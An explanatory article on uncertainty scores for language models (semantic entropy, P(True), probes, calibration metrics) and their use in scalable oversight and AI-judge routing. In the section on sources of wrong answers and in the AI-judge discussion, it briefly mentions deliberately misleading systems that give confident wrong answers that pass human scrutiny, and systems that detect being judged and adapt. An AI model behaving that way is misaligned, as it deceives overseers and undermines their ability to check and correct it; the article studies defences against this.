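# Uncertainty estimation for large language models as a means of scalable oversight

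## Supervising answers that people cannot check

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text and writes by sampling from them. Uncertainty estimation means working out how likely one of the model's answers is to be wrong without knowing the right answer. Researchers do this by looking at the probabilities, asking the same question several times and comparing the replies, questioning the model about its own answer, or reading its internal activations. Each method produces an uncertainty score, a number that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong. Some researchers hope these scores could help people supervise AI systems on questions where the people themselves cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one.

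*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that, under identical instructions, answers the question "What is the target of Sotorasib?" sometimes with KRAS G12C and sometimes with KRAS G12D. KRAS is a protein that is mutated in many cancers, and the final letter identifies the amino acid that replaces the normal one at position 12. Sotorasib targets G12C, and the US drug regulator, the FDA (2021), approved it for lung cancer only in patients in whom an approved test had found that mutation. An oncologist would notice the wrong letter, but a patient could not tell from the model's fluent answer whether it was the correct one.

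That patient could still look the answer up on the drug label. Many harder questions have no such reference, and either nobody can check the answer or the few people who can are expensive to hire.

### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks where people cannot reliably judge the output unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, want supervision that stays reliable even after models reach broadly human-level performance. Supervision includes training models as well as checking their answers. Developers commonly train models on human ratings, so when a rater approves a plausible wrong answer, the error gets through and training also rewards similar answers.

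In 2022 no model broadly outperformed its supervisors, so Bowman and colleagues needed a stand-in for supervising one that did. They used "sandwiching", which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in her essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). Researchers pick a task on which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another, then look for ways to help the weaker group reproduce the stronger group's judgments. Cotra's running example was health advice from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that had learned a lot about medicine but tended to write like a random internet user.

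Bowman and colleagues turned this into a protocol with two loops. In the inner loop, non-experts prompt, retrain or otherwise work on the model until they are convinced it does the task reliably. They may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts then examine the result. In the outer loop, researchers revise the oversight method and start again. The goal is a method that works in the inner loop on the first attempt, because people supervising a system more capable than any expert would have no outer loop in which to correct their mistakes.

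The first experiment by Bowman and colleagues was looser than this. Participants answered exam questions, or questions about a story too long to read in the time allowed. They could only chat with the model, answer keys replaced the experts, and each participant saw the correct answer after every question. Bowman and colleagues concede that showing the answers removes one of the main difficulties, since real supervisors must decide for themselves when a method is reliable enough to use. Uncertainty scores have the same problem, because researchers test them on questions with known answers, and anyone who applies them to questions nobody can grade must assume the scores work the same way there.

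Bowman and colleagues illustrate the protocol by imagining non-clinicians who try to get sound medical advice from a model. They might first ask a question in many different ways and accept an answer only if the model gives it consistently and supports it with consistent, reasonable-sounding evidence. Bowman and colleagues add that this technique is "not guaranteed to succeed across the board". Many uncertainty scores more or less automate the consistency part of this technique and express the result as a number.

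### The proposal and its stated limits

Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford proposed semantic entropy, a score that measures how much a model's sampled answers vary when answers with the same meaning are counted as one. They write that it makes progress on "a portion of the problem of providing scalable oversight" by catching errors "that people might otherwise find plausible". These errors are confabulations, wrong answers so arbitrary that an irrelevant detail such as the random seed can change them. They also write that the method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad", because they believe such errors have different causes and need separate treatment.

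In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) ask why, if a model carries some internal sign of its own uncertainty, ordinary training on human feedback would not already have made use of it. They answer that such training is limited by the supervisors' ability to spot specific errors. Ideally, a model would change its behaviour whenever it is uncertain, including where the supervisor could not have evaluated the response. They therefore suggest that classifiers that detect uncertainty "may be useful primitives", or building blocks, for scalable oversight. Their experiments test whether a small model's activations predict when a larger model will be confident about the next word, not whether such classifiers improve oversight.

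In Google DeepMind's proposal, the AI overseer has to estimate its own uncertainty. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, expect careful human oversight to be too expensive for every action of a powerful system, so a cheaper AI "judge" would do most of the overseeing. Because the judge will often be weaker than the system it assesses, it should "seek out further guidance when needed", which requires it to recognise what it doesn't know. They say its confidence should match how often it agrees with the most reliable oversight available.

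Farquhar and colleagues measure the uncertainty of the model that wrote the answer, while Shah and colleagues want the uncertainty of a second model that reads it. If the first model always gives the same wrong answer, there is no spread to measure, but the second model might still be uncertain whether it is correct. However, Shah and colleagues call language models "spotty" at reporting their uncertainty. They also point out that a system may detect that it is being judged and adapt, which most uncertainty estimation methods do not account for.

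### Probabilities, samples and entropy

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given a context x, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer s with N tokens is the product of the steps:

P(s | x) = P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | s₁, x) × … × P(s_N | s₁ … s_N₋₁, x)

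The probability a model assigns to an answer is the product of its token probabilities. Each of these is at most one, so long answers get lower probabilities than short ones even when the model has no uncertainty about the content. An answer with many natural phrasings also gets a lower probability for each phrasing, because the probability is divided among them.

One question can get different answers because the program picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the picking is. At temperature 1 the program uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower temperatures make the most likely tokens even more likely to be picked. Farquhar and colleagues drew their samples at temperature 1 to see how much the answers varied. They took one more answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's best attempt and graded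 it as right or wrong.

Entropy puts a number on the spread. If the possible answers y have probabilities p(y), then

H = −Σ p(y) ln p(y)

If a model answers the sotorasib question ten times, the share of each answer can be used as its probability. Five answers of G12C and five of G12D give an entropy of ln 2, about 0.69, and a nine-to-one split gives about 0.33. Ten identical answers give zero, so the model looks equally certain whether all ten are G12C or all ten are G12D.

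High entropy is ambiguous too. Ahdritz and colleagues illustrate this with two openings about a Swedish lake. "Vänern is the largest lake in" has more or less one right continuation, so a model that spreads its probability widely there lacks knowledge. This is epistemic uncertainty. "Vänern is" has many acceptable continuations, so the spread comes from the language itself. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and no amount of training data or model size removes it. An overseer wants to know about epistemic uncertainty, but an open question with several good answers also produces scattered replies, none of which need be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues do not separate the two kinds in their analysis. Ahdritz and colleagues try to, using a larger model as the reference. If the small model is uncertain and the large one is not, they count the uncertainty as epistemic. If both are uncertain,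 the kind of uncertainty remains unclear, because the large model may also lack the knowledge.

### Four sources of wrong answers

Farquhar and colleagues think "hallucination", the usual word for a model's false statements, is unhelpful because it covers errors with different causes. They distinguish four kinds of error, and a patient who reads "KRAS G12D" could be seeing any of the four.

The answer may be a confabulation, an arbitrary guess made because training left the model with no firm association between the drug and either variant. Chance then determines the letter, and another run might produce the other one. The answer may instead be a learned misconception. If the wrong letter had dominated the training text, the model would reproduce it with high probability on every run. A third possibility is a systematic fault of reasoning or generalisation, for example when a model applies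 to sotorasib a pattern that holds for other drugs. This fault recurs on each run because the same steps lead to it.

The remaining source is deliberate misleading, in which a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward, as Farquhar and colleagues put it. Shah and colleagues count this as misalignment. In one of their examples, an AI system gives confident answers that stand up to human scrutiny, even though it knows they are incorrect. They distinguish misalignment from mistakes, in which the system did not know that its output would cause harm. They use "know" very broadly, to include a bias instilled by training even when the system has nothing like a plan.

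Misconceptions, reasoning faults and deliberate misleading all tend to produce self-consistent errors, which are wrong answers that the model repeats in every sample. But a misconception that appears alongside the truth in the training text could produce a mixture of answers, and a reasoning fault could occur in only some samples. A score based on resampling depends on whether the answer changes, whatever the reason.

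### Three uses and the people they rely on

The least demanding use of an uncertainty score is abstention, where the system declines to answer when the score passes a threshold. The patient does not have to judge any medical content, but needs somewhere else to take the question and depends on whoever set the threshold. Patients who learn that the system declines when it is unsure may well place more trust in the answers it does give, including its self-consistent errors.

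A warning leaves the answer in place and marks it as doubtful. Ahdritz and colleagues suggest highlighting the individual tokens where the model seems to lack knowledge. This assumes that the reader notices the mark and can act on it. An oncologist who sees a highlighted "D" can check that one letter. A layperson learns that something may be wrong but has little to check it against except the system's other output. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which an image classifier mistook a benign but irregular mole for melanoma, and a language model justified the verdict by saying that the two halves of the shape did not match. Asymmetry is a real criterion for melanoma, so the explanation sounds right to anyone who cannot see that the criterion has been misapplied. Orson Xu, who led the study, says in Columbia DBMI's *The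 Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that for a less experienced user "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence". Xu would like health systems to be able to give the warning "You should not rely heavily on this answer". To give it when it is needed, a system must have an uncertainty score that is high for unreliable answers.

Routing accepts the machine's judgment when its confidence is high and sends everything else to a person or a stronger model. The judge that asks for guidance works this way, and Shah and colleagues also sketch a longer chain in which cheap filters pass suspicious cases to progressively more careful and expensive ones. Routing assumes that the recipient does better than the machine on the cases it receives, which will often be the hard ones. An oncologist meets that condition for sotorasib, but nobody meets it on a question beyond every expert, at least without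 further help, such as a debate in which two AI systems attack each other's answers in front of a human judge. The recipient also needs time and some independence. Shah and colleagues warn that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, and would then add nothing. Even a good recipient cannot correct an error the machine makes with high confidence, because routing does not send it on.

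Farquhar and colleagues mention that a system could also respond to a high uncertainty score by searching for documents before it answers. This relies on the search, rather than a person, to resolve the uncertainty.

### Grading a score

Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. When it is perfect, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Bowman and colleagues measure calibration error by sorting answers into five bins by confidence and averaging the gaps between each bin's accuracy and its central confidence. A bin centred on 42% whose answers are right 39% of the time has a gap of three points.

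A model can be perfectly calibrated without helping an overseer decide which answers to doubt. Ahdritz and colleagues observe that a model is perfectly calibrated if it spreads its probability evenly over the options of a balanced multiple-choice test. With four options, its confidence is always 25% and it is right 25% of the time. Two other measures directly assess whether confidence helps identify wrong answers, and five invented answers are enough to show how they work.

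| Uncertainty score | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | wrong |
| 0.5 | right |
| 0.3 | right |
| 0.2 | wrong |
| 0.1 | right |

AUROC is the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a random right one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.2, and each is compared with three right answers, making six pairs. If the wrong answer at 0.9 outranks all three right ones and the wrong answer at 0.2 outranks only one, the AUROC is 4/6, or 0.67. Halving every score would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A score can therefore rank answers well and still be useless as a probability.

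Rejection accuracy is the accuracy that remains after the system throws out its least certain answers. With all five answers it is 60%. Dropping the one at 0.9 raises it to 75%. Dropping the next two, which were right, lowers it to 50%, because the confident error at 0.2 is now one of only two answers left. Farquhar and colleagues summarize the whole curve, from keeping every answer to keeping almost none, by the area under it, which they call AURAC. AURAC tracks what a user of an abstaining system would experience more closely than AUROC does, but it also rises when the model gets more questions right, so a model with a higher AURAC does not necessarily have a better uncertainty score.

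## How uncertainty scores are computed

A model can phrase the same answer in many ways. When asked what sotorasib targets, it may write "KRAS G12C", "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" or "The drug inhibits the G12C mutant of KRAS". A word-for-word comparison counts these as three different answers, so the entropy is high even though they mean the same thing. Semantic entropy avoids this by grouping the answers by meaning and then computing the entropy over the groups.

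### Naive entropy

Farquhar and colleagues use the name naive entropy for the version without grouping. In principle it is the entropy formula applied to every possible answer, but nobody can list every text a model might write. A program therefore draws M answers and averages their negative log probabilities. Likely answers turn up more often in the sample, so the average approximates the full sum. Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, give the estimate as

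NE(x) ≈ −(1/M) Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ) ln P(sᵢ | x)

where sᵢ is the i-th sampled answer and Nᵢ is the number of tokens in it.

Dividing by Nᵢ, called length normalisation, stops answers from looking uncertain merely because they are long. An answer of four tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a total probability of 0.66, while twelve such tokens have a total of 0.28. After normalisation, both answers score 0.9. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this assumes an answer's expected uncertainty does not depend on its length. Length normalisation has had some success in practice, but they say it has "little theoretical justification in the literature".

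### Semantic entropy step by step

To compute semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues first draw ten answers from one model at temperature 1, changing only the random seed. To exclude very unlikely tokens, they sample each token from at most the 50 most likely, and only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. They did not find the method particularly sensitive to such settings.

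The next step groups the answers by entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" entails "Sotorasib targets a KRAS mutant", but not the reverse, so they go into different groups. The entailment check includes the question, because a short answer such as "KRAS G12C" is not a claim on its own.

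The program takes the answers one at a time and compares each with the first member of every existing group. Each comparison checks for entailment in both directions. If no group matches, the answer starts a new one. Ten answers that all agree need nine comparisons, and ten that all differ need 45.

A second model makes these checks. Farquhar and colleagues tried DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model specialised for predicting entailment, and general-purpose models prompted to judge whether one answer entails or contradicts another. For sentence-length answers they chose GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model whose judgments agreed well with those of human raters.

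Grouping answers incorrectly changes the score. In one example, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of the sampled answers gave 1998 and others 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in two groups and wrongly predicted a confabulation.

A variant called kernel language entropy would treat those two answers as partly alike. It replaces the groups with a graph that links two answers more strongly when each entails the other than when entailment holds in only one direction (*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2026). The score is the von Neumann entropy (a version of entropy for matrices) of a similarity matrix built from the graph.

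The opposite mistake is more dangerous for an overseer. If the entailment model treated G12C and G12D as the same answer, the uncertainty score would be low and the overseer would miss the disagreement.

The last step is to compute the entropy of the groups. In theory, the probability of a meaning c is the total probability of all the texts that express it:

P(c | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over every text s with meaning c

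SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) ln P(c | x), summed over every meaning c

In practice, the program can only add up the answers it has sampled. It gives each answer a weight wᵢ, which is its length-normalised probability, then adds the weights within each group and divides by the total for all groups:

wᵢ = P(sᵢ | x)^(1/Nᵢ)

P(Cₖ | x) = (sum of wᵢ in group k) / (sum of all wᵢ)

SE(x) ≈ −Σₖ P(Cₖ | x) ln P(Cₖ | x)

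Suppose six answers name G12C with weights of 0.8 each, three name G12D with weights of 0.5 each, and one names G12V with a weight of 0.3. The group sums are 4.8, 1.5 and 0.3. These need to be normalized because a probability cannot exceed 1. Dividing each sum by the total of 6.6 gives probabilities of about 0.73, 0.23 and 0.05, and the entropy is 0.71.

### The discrete version and the agreement rate

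GPT-4 did not reveal its token probabilities when Farquhar and colleagues ran their experiments, so they also devised a version that needs only the text of the answers. Discrete semantic entropy replaces each group's probability with its share of the samples. If nₖ of the M answers fall into group k, then

DSE(x) = −Σₖ (nₖ/M) ln(nₖ/M)

For the same ten answers, the shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. They contribute 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23 to the entropy, for a total of 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy when the formula uses natural logarithms). The standard version gave the lower value of 0.71 because the G12C answers also had the highest token probabilities.

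A simpler score is the agreement rate, which is the size of the largest group divided by M. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls it "sampling repetition". Self-consistency, which picks the most common answer, gives the agreement rate with no extra computation.

| Sizes of the groups among ten answers | Discrete semantic entropy (nats) | Agreement rate |
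|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.90 | 0.6 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.23 | 0.6 |
| ten groups of 1 | 2.30 | 0.1 |

The two middle rows have the same agreement rate because that measure ignores how the minority answers are distributed. Entropy is higher when those answers are scattered. Three votes for G12D might mean that the model has learned a competing association, while four different letters look more like guessing. Experiments are needed to test whether this distinction helps find wrong answers.

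Like entropy, the agreement rate cannot detect self-consistent errors, because ten identical answers get the best possible score even if they are all wrong.

Varying the question as well as the random seed is a partial remedy. Kang and colleagues describe a method called Self-Detection, which rewords each question five times, groups the answers by entailment and computes the entropy of the groups. This resembles the questioning technique that Bowman and colleagues imagined for their non-clinicians. It can expose errors that depend on the wording, but if the model gives the same wrong answer to every version of the question, the uncertainty score is still zero.

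Kang and colleagues also distinguish scores for a question from scores for a particular answer. Semantic entropy is a score for the question. If nine sampled answers are G12C and one is G12D, the entropy is 0.33, and a patient who receives the G12D answer sees the same reassuring score as a patient who receives G12C. Farquhar and colleagues reduce this risk by grading a separate low-temperature answer, which is more likely to come from the largest group. The agreement rate can easily be adapted to score a particular answer by counting the samples that match it instead of those that match the most common answer.

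### Longer texts

A paragraph makes many claims, and two paragraphs may agree on some and disagree on others. Resampling each sentence does not solve this problem. Farquhar and colleagues found that one version of a sentence in a biography might describe the person's family and the next the person's profession. This variation reflects the different orders in which the model could present the facts rather than uncertainty about them.

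To score a paragraph, the method checks one claim at a time. A language model splits the paragraph into separate factual claims. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer. The model that wrote the paragraph then answers each question three times, as briefly as possible. The program computes discrete semantic entropy over the three new answers and the original claim, then averages the result over the six questions. Including the original claim ties the score to what the paragraph said and helps detect questions that the model has understood in a completely different way.

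Suppose a biography says that a chemist was born in Leeds in 1952. If two of the six questions split the four items into two equal groups, each of those questions has an entropy of 0.69. If the items agree fully on the other four questions, those have an entropy of 0, and the average across all six is 0.23. A question that misses the doubtful part of a claim can therefore lower the score. Farquhar and colleagues say that writing the questions is the main source of errors, and that the questions sometimes miss obvious aspects of a fact.

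They made two further adjustments. First, DeBERTa checks entailment here and misses slightly more entailments than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so two texts count as having the same meaning if either entails the other and neither contradicts the other. The second adjustment handles refusals. GPT-4 often replied that the information was unavailable, and several such replies would mean the same thing and produce a low entropy. The program therefore sets the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

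The test set had 21 biographies written by GPT-4, with 150 claims in total, or about seven each. Checking each claim takes 18 new answers, so an average biography takes almost 130, plus the work of extracting the claims and writing the questions.

### Length-normalised probability

The score that requires the least computation uses only the probabilities that the model produces anyway while writing its answer. The weight wᵢ from the semantic entropy formula can serve as a confidence level for a single answer. Its reciprocal, 1/wᵢ, is called perplexity, and higher perplexity means more uncertainty.

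Averaging over tokens can hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. In a twelve-token sentence about sotorasib, the final letter of "G12C" might have a probability of 0.5 and each of the other eleven tokens 0.99. The length-normalised probability would be 0.94, even though the model is very unsure of the medically important letter. Kang and colleagues describe two methods, MARS and TokenSAR, that give more weight to tokens that answer the question or carry more of the meaning. The score also depends on wording, because an unusual phrasing of a correct answer has a low probability.

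### P(True)

Another approach is to ask the model whether its own answer is correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the model a question and a proposed answer, followed by the options "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score is the probability that the model assigns to option A:

P(True) = P("(A)" | question, proposed answer, options)

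When the prompt contained only the question and a proposed answer, P(True) tended to be close to 50% and was poorly calibrated. Kadavath and colleagues improved the method by also showing the model five of its own sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas". In their example, the model has to judge whether James Monroe was the third US president, and the five ideas are Thomas Jefferson (twice), James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington. Because the prompt now shows how much the samples vary, P(True) can also reflect their consistency.

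Calibration also improved when the prompt began with 20 examples, each showing a question, a proposed answer and whether that answer was right. This requires some graded answers, though far fewer than training a classifier would.

Surveys differ on what access P(True) requires. Kang and colleagues list it as a black-box method, which needs only the model's text. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists it as white-box, a category it uses for any method that relies on token probabilities. The original version uses a token probability. When GPT-4's probabilities were unavailable, however, Farquhar and colleagues asked the model for a yes or no ten times and used the share of yes replies to estimate the probability.

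P(True) rates a particular answer, so it can indicate high uncertainty even when the model gives that answer every time, which semantic entropy cannot do. But the same model produces both the answer and the rating, so whatever caused a wrong answer may also lead the model to rate it as correct. Kadavath and colleagues expected models to find their own samples harder to judge than answers written by people, partly because a model may be overconfident about its own output.

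### Stated confidence

The user can also ask the model how confident it is. Xia and colleagues describe prompting the model for an answer together with a confidence level, and several variations. The model can propose several answers, each with its own confidence, and keep the highest-rated one. It can answer first and rate the answer in a second round, or express its confidence in words instead of numbers. In other methods, the model gives a confidence level for each step of its reasoning, or the user samples several answers with their stated confidences and combines them.

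Asking a model to state its confidence in an answer requires only text and costs little, so it is practical for people who use a model through a commercial service. But the model produces "85%" the way it produces the rest of its reply, by choosing likely tokens, and nothing in the procedure ensures that 85% of such answers are right. Developers can train models to give percentages that match their accuracy more closely.

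### Probes trained on graded answers

As a model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. These activations may contain information about uncertainty that does not appear in the answer. A probe is a small classifier trained to extract that information.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Quantification for LLMs*, start with questions whose answers are known. The model answers them, and each answer y receives a grade s(y, y_true) between 0 and 1 for how well it matches the reference answer. They then run the question and answer through the model again and record activations from its hidden layers, along with the entropy of the next-token probabilities at each position. A small model g learns to predict the grade from these features:

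g(x, y) ≈ E[s(y, y_true) | x, y]

For a new question, the program records the same features, and g estimates the grade without a reference answer. A low estimate means high uncertainty. If only token probabilities are available, the probe can use the entropies alone.

Liu and colleagues also propose a version for closed models. A second, open model processes the question and the closed model's answer, and the probe uses the second model's activations. The resulting score can still predict errors, but it no longer measures the uncertainty of the model that generated the answer. The method works more like a verifier, a separate system that assesses answers.

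A related method predicts whether a model can answer a question before it tries. Kadavath and colleagues call this P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each question and graded them. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". They added an output layer for the prediction and fine-tuned the whole model along with it. They also considered training the model to write its confidence as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

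P(IK) estimates how often a model's sampled answers will be right, which is not always the same as whether the model knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with an example. A model asked to name a composite integer between 1 and 100 would be right about 75% of the time if it picked integers at random.

### Semantic entropy probes

In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train a probe to predict whether semantic entropy will be high or low. They don't need to grade any answers for this, because a program can determine whether semantic entropy is high or low from samples alone.

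For each training question, they record the activations at one layer and one token position. They then sample ten answers at temperature 1 and compute the discrete semantic entropy. A threshold divides the questions into a high group and a low group. They choose it to minimise the squared differences between the entropies and the average of the group to which each belongs. Logistic regression then learns a weight for each activation:

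P(high entropy | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w the list of learned weights and b a constant. Once trained, the probe needs one pass through the model and no additional samples. It can use activations from near the end of the answer or from the last token of the question. The second option would let a system decline a question before generating an answer.

To check that the probe responds to semantic entropy, Kossen and colleagues added background passages containing the answers to a set of trivia questions. The average semantic entropy of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates also fell, although its training data had contained no such passages. The result on a biomedical test set was less reassuring because many of the questions had yes-or-no answers, which allow few meanings and so tend to have low entropy.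 The researchers believe a probe could score well there just by recognising the type of question.

The probe also inherits the main weakness of semantic entropy. If the model gives the same wrong answer ten times, that question gets a low-entropy label in the training data, and the probe learns to give similar questions low uncertainty scores.

### Access, cost and graded answers

| Score | Access to the model | Extra work for each new answer | Graded answers needed? |
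|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised probability | token probabilities | almost none | no |
| Semantic entropy | text and token probabilities | about ten samples, plus entailment checks | no |
| Discrete semantic entropy | text | about ten samples, plus entailment checks | no |
| Agreement rate | text | about ten samples, plus matching | no |
| P(True) | probability of one token, or text if sampled | one short query, plus any samples shown or drawn | only for solved examples |
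| Stated confidence | text | a few tokens or a second query | no |
| Probe trained on correctness | activations, possibly from a second model | one pass or less | yes |
| Semantic entropy probe | activations | one pass or less | no |

Sampling repeated answers accounts for most of the compute. Kossen and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes five to ten times as much compute as an ordinary answer, and Xia and colleagues say that an entailment classifier adds much less than the repeated answers do. Probes shift the compute to training, which explains why Ou and colleagues rate the resource consumption of semantic entropy probes as high, while Kossen and colleagues say the probes need little compute.

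The last column matters most for scalable oversight because questions that nobody can check have no graded answers. A correctness probe therefore has to learn from easier questions. Farquhar and colleagues say that the patterns such a classifier learns often fail to hold in new situations and for confabulations that human overseers cannot identify.

Some uncertainty scores, such as entropy, can be computed without graded answers, but an overseer cannot tell from an entropy of 0.90 alone how many answers with that score are wrong. To set the threshold at which a system should abstain, the overseer needs either graded answers from similar questions or a limit on how many cases people can review. With only a review limit, the overseer can decide how many answers to check but cannot estimate how many errors remain among the rest.

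A method can also depend on graded answers through its settings. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal et al., 2026) replaces the entailment checks with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The method groups nearby answers and picks a real answer to represent each group, so a person can inspect the grouping. This is meant to avoid the many pairwise checks and the opaque decisions of an entailment model. But two settings control how tight the groups must be and when to stop splitting them, and the researchers choose the values that give the best AUROC for each model and dataset, which requires knowing which answers were wrong.

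### Correcting for meanings that never appeared

Ten samples may miss some of the answers a model could give. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared discrete semantic entropy at ordinary sample sizes with a reference value based on 100 samples and their probabilities. The smaller samples underestimated the entropy on average. Under a simple statistical model in which a few meanings are common and the rest increasingly rare, ten samples can be expected to miss at least one meaning if there are more than four meanings in total.

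Ecologists have the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. A useful clue is the number of species seen only once. If f₁ is the number of meanings that appear in just one of the M samples, the Good-Turing estimate of how well the sample covers the possibilities is

C = 1 − f₁/M

Groups of 6, 3 and 1 give a coverage of 0.9, while groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1 give only 0.6. Chao and Shen, who worked on measuring ecological diversity, built this into an entropy formula in 2003. With pₖ as the share of group k, it is

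H = −Σₖ [C pₖ ln(C pₖ)] / [1 − (1 − C pₖ)^M]

The formula reduces each observed meaning's share to make room for unseen meanings, then gives extra weight to rare meanings because a sample could easily have missed them. For the groups of 6, 3 and 1, the entropy rises from 0.90 to 1.06. For the more scattered groups of 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1, it rises from 1.23 to 1.84, which widens the gap between the two sets from 0.33 to 0.78.

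McCabe and colleagues refine this with a second estimate of the number of meanings, based on how strongly the answers entail one another, and use the larger of the two. *SENECA* (2026) proposes another way to estimate entropy from small samples. The Chao-Shen correction has no effect on ten identical answers, because no meaning appears only once, so coverage is 1 and the entropy remains zero.

### Scoring answers that all agree

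In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) try to measure uncertainty when all the samples agree and entropy is therefore zero. They report that in some datasets, the model was wrong on nearly half of the questions where this happened. Entropy cannot distinguish these wrong answers from right ones, so they look for a signal in the logits, the raw scores that a model computes for possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities.

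The conversion discards information, because only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. With two possible tokens, logits of 10 and 8 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 3 and 1. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that larger logits indicate that a model has had adequate training in an area. They keep the sampling and grouping of semantic entropy but compute an "energy" for each group of answers:

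U(Cₖ) = −(1/M) Σᵢ (1/Nᵢ) Σₜ z(sᵢₜ)

The outer sum runs over the answers in group k, and z(sᵢₜ) is the logit of the t-th token in answer i. Large logits and large groups both lower the energy, and lower energy means lower uncertainty. Two questions can now receive different scores even if the model gives ten matching answers to each. On questions where all the samples agreed, energy separated right from wrong answers somewhat better than chance.

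The method requires access to logits, which rules it out for many closed models. It should help most when a model repeats a wrong answer on a subject that was rare in its training data. Common misconceptions are harder to detect because, if logits do reflect how much training data covered a subject, an error that appeared often in that data could also have large logits, and therefore energy as low as that of a well-known fact.

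## What mathematical results allow and rule out

Entropy, energy and the other scores that need no graded answers are computed without the correct answer. This alone limits what they can establish.

### The same score in two worlds

If the same language model existed in two worlds, one where sotorasib targets KRAS G12C and one where it targets KRAS G12D, it would assign the same probabilities in both, and any score computed from those probabilities would also be the same. If every sampled answer were G12C, the entropy would be zero in both worlds, but the answer would be correct only in the first. A low uncertainty score therefore indicates a correct answer only if the model's confident answers happen to be right.

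Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, prove a version of this for models that list or count the objects in an image. Two different scenes can produce the same outputs, so no rule based only on outputs can certify that a report is accurate. Disagreement does reveal an error, even when the true count is unknown, because two different counts of the same scene can't both be right.

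Examining the model's activations does not solve the problem, because they are also the same in both worlds. Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, writes that in the worst case no internal signal can certify factual truth. Karpowicz proposes checking whether an answer follows from evidence that someone outside the model has approved, but this check can still accept false answers and reject correct ones.

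The two-worlds argument keeps the model fixed while the truth changes, which rarely happens in practice. If sotorasib had targeted G12D, the drug label and the research papers would have been different, and training on them would have produced a different model. Uncertainty scores can work at all only because the model depends on the truth in this way. The dependence is weakest where the training text would have been much the same either way, as with a widespread misconception or a fact that nobody wrote down. For a question nobody has answered yet, it rests entirely on how well the model reasons from what is known.

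Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that most uncertainty scores are a form of unsupervised clustering, which can measure how tightly a model's answers or beliefs group together but not whether they are true. They include P(True) because, they say, it tests whether an answer falls in a high-confidence region of the model's internal states. They exempt ensembles of separately trained models, as well as classifiers trained on graded answers, which they recommend.

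The scores look less alike in one of Chen and colleagues' own results. They compared the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain in a set of science questions. The lists from semantic entropy and P(True) shared only about 15% of their questions, when chance alone would give 10%. They see this as evidence that the scores lack an external standard. It may also mean that the two methods respond to different things, in which case using both could catch more errors than using either alone.

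### What entropy assumes

Ma and colleagues, who proposed semantic energy, trace the problem to what the probabilities mean. A model's probability for an answer compares it with the other answers the model might give. It is not the chance that the answer is true. They say that entropy represents uncertainty accurately only under two assumptions:

1. The training distribution matches the real world perfectly, so that the model has seen all possible responses.
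2. The model has fitted the training distribution without bias.

A language model may give almost no probability to a correct answer that is missing from its training text, and the other answers then share nearly all of the probability. Ma and colleagues add that small errors accumulate over the many tokens in an answer.

The first assumption requires the training distribution to match the truth, not just real text, because a model that perfectly matched everything people write would also reproduce their misconceptions. But an overseer who only wants to know which answers to check first does not need accurate probabilities, and entropy can still rank answers usefully when both assumptions fail.

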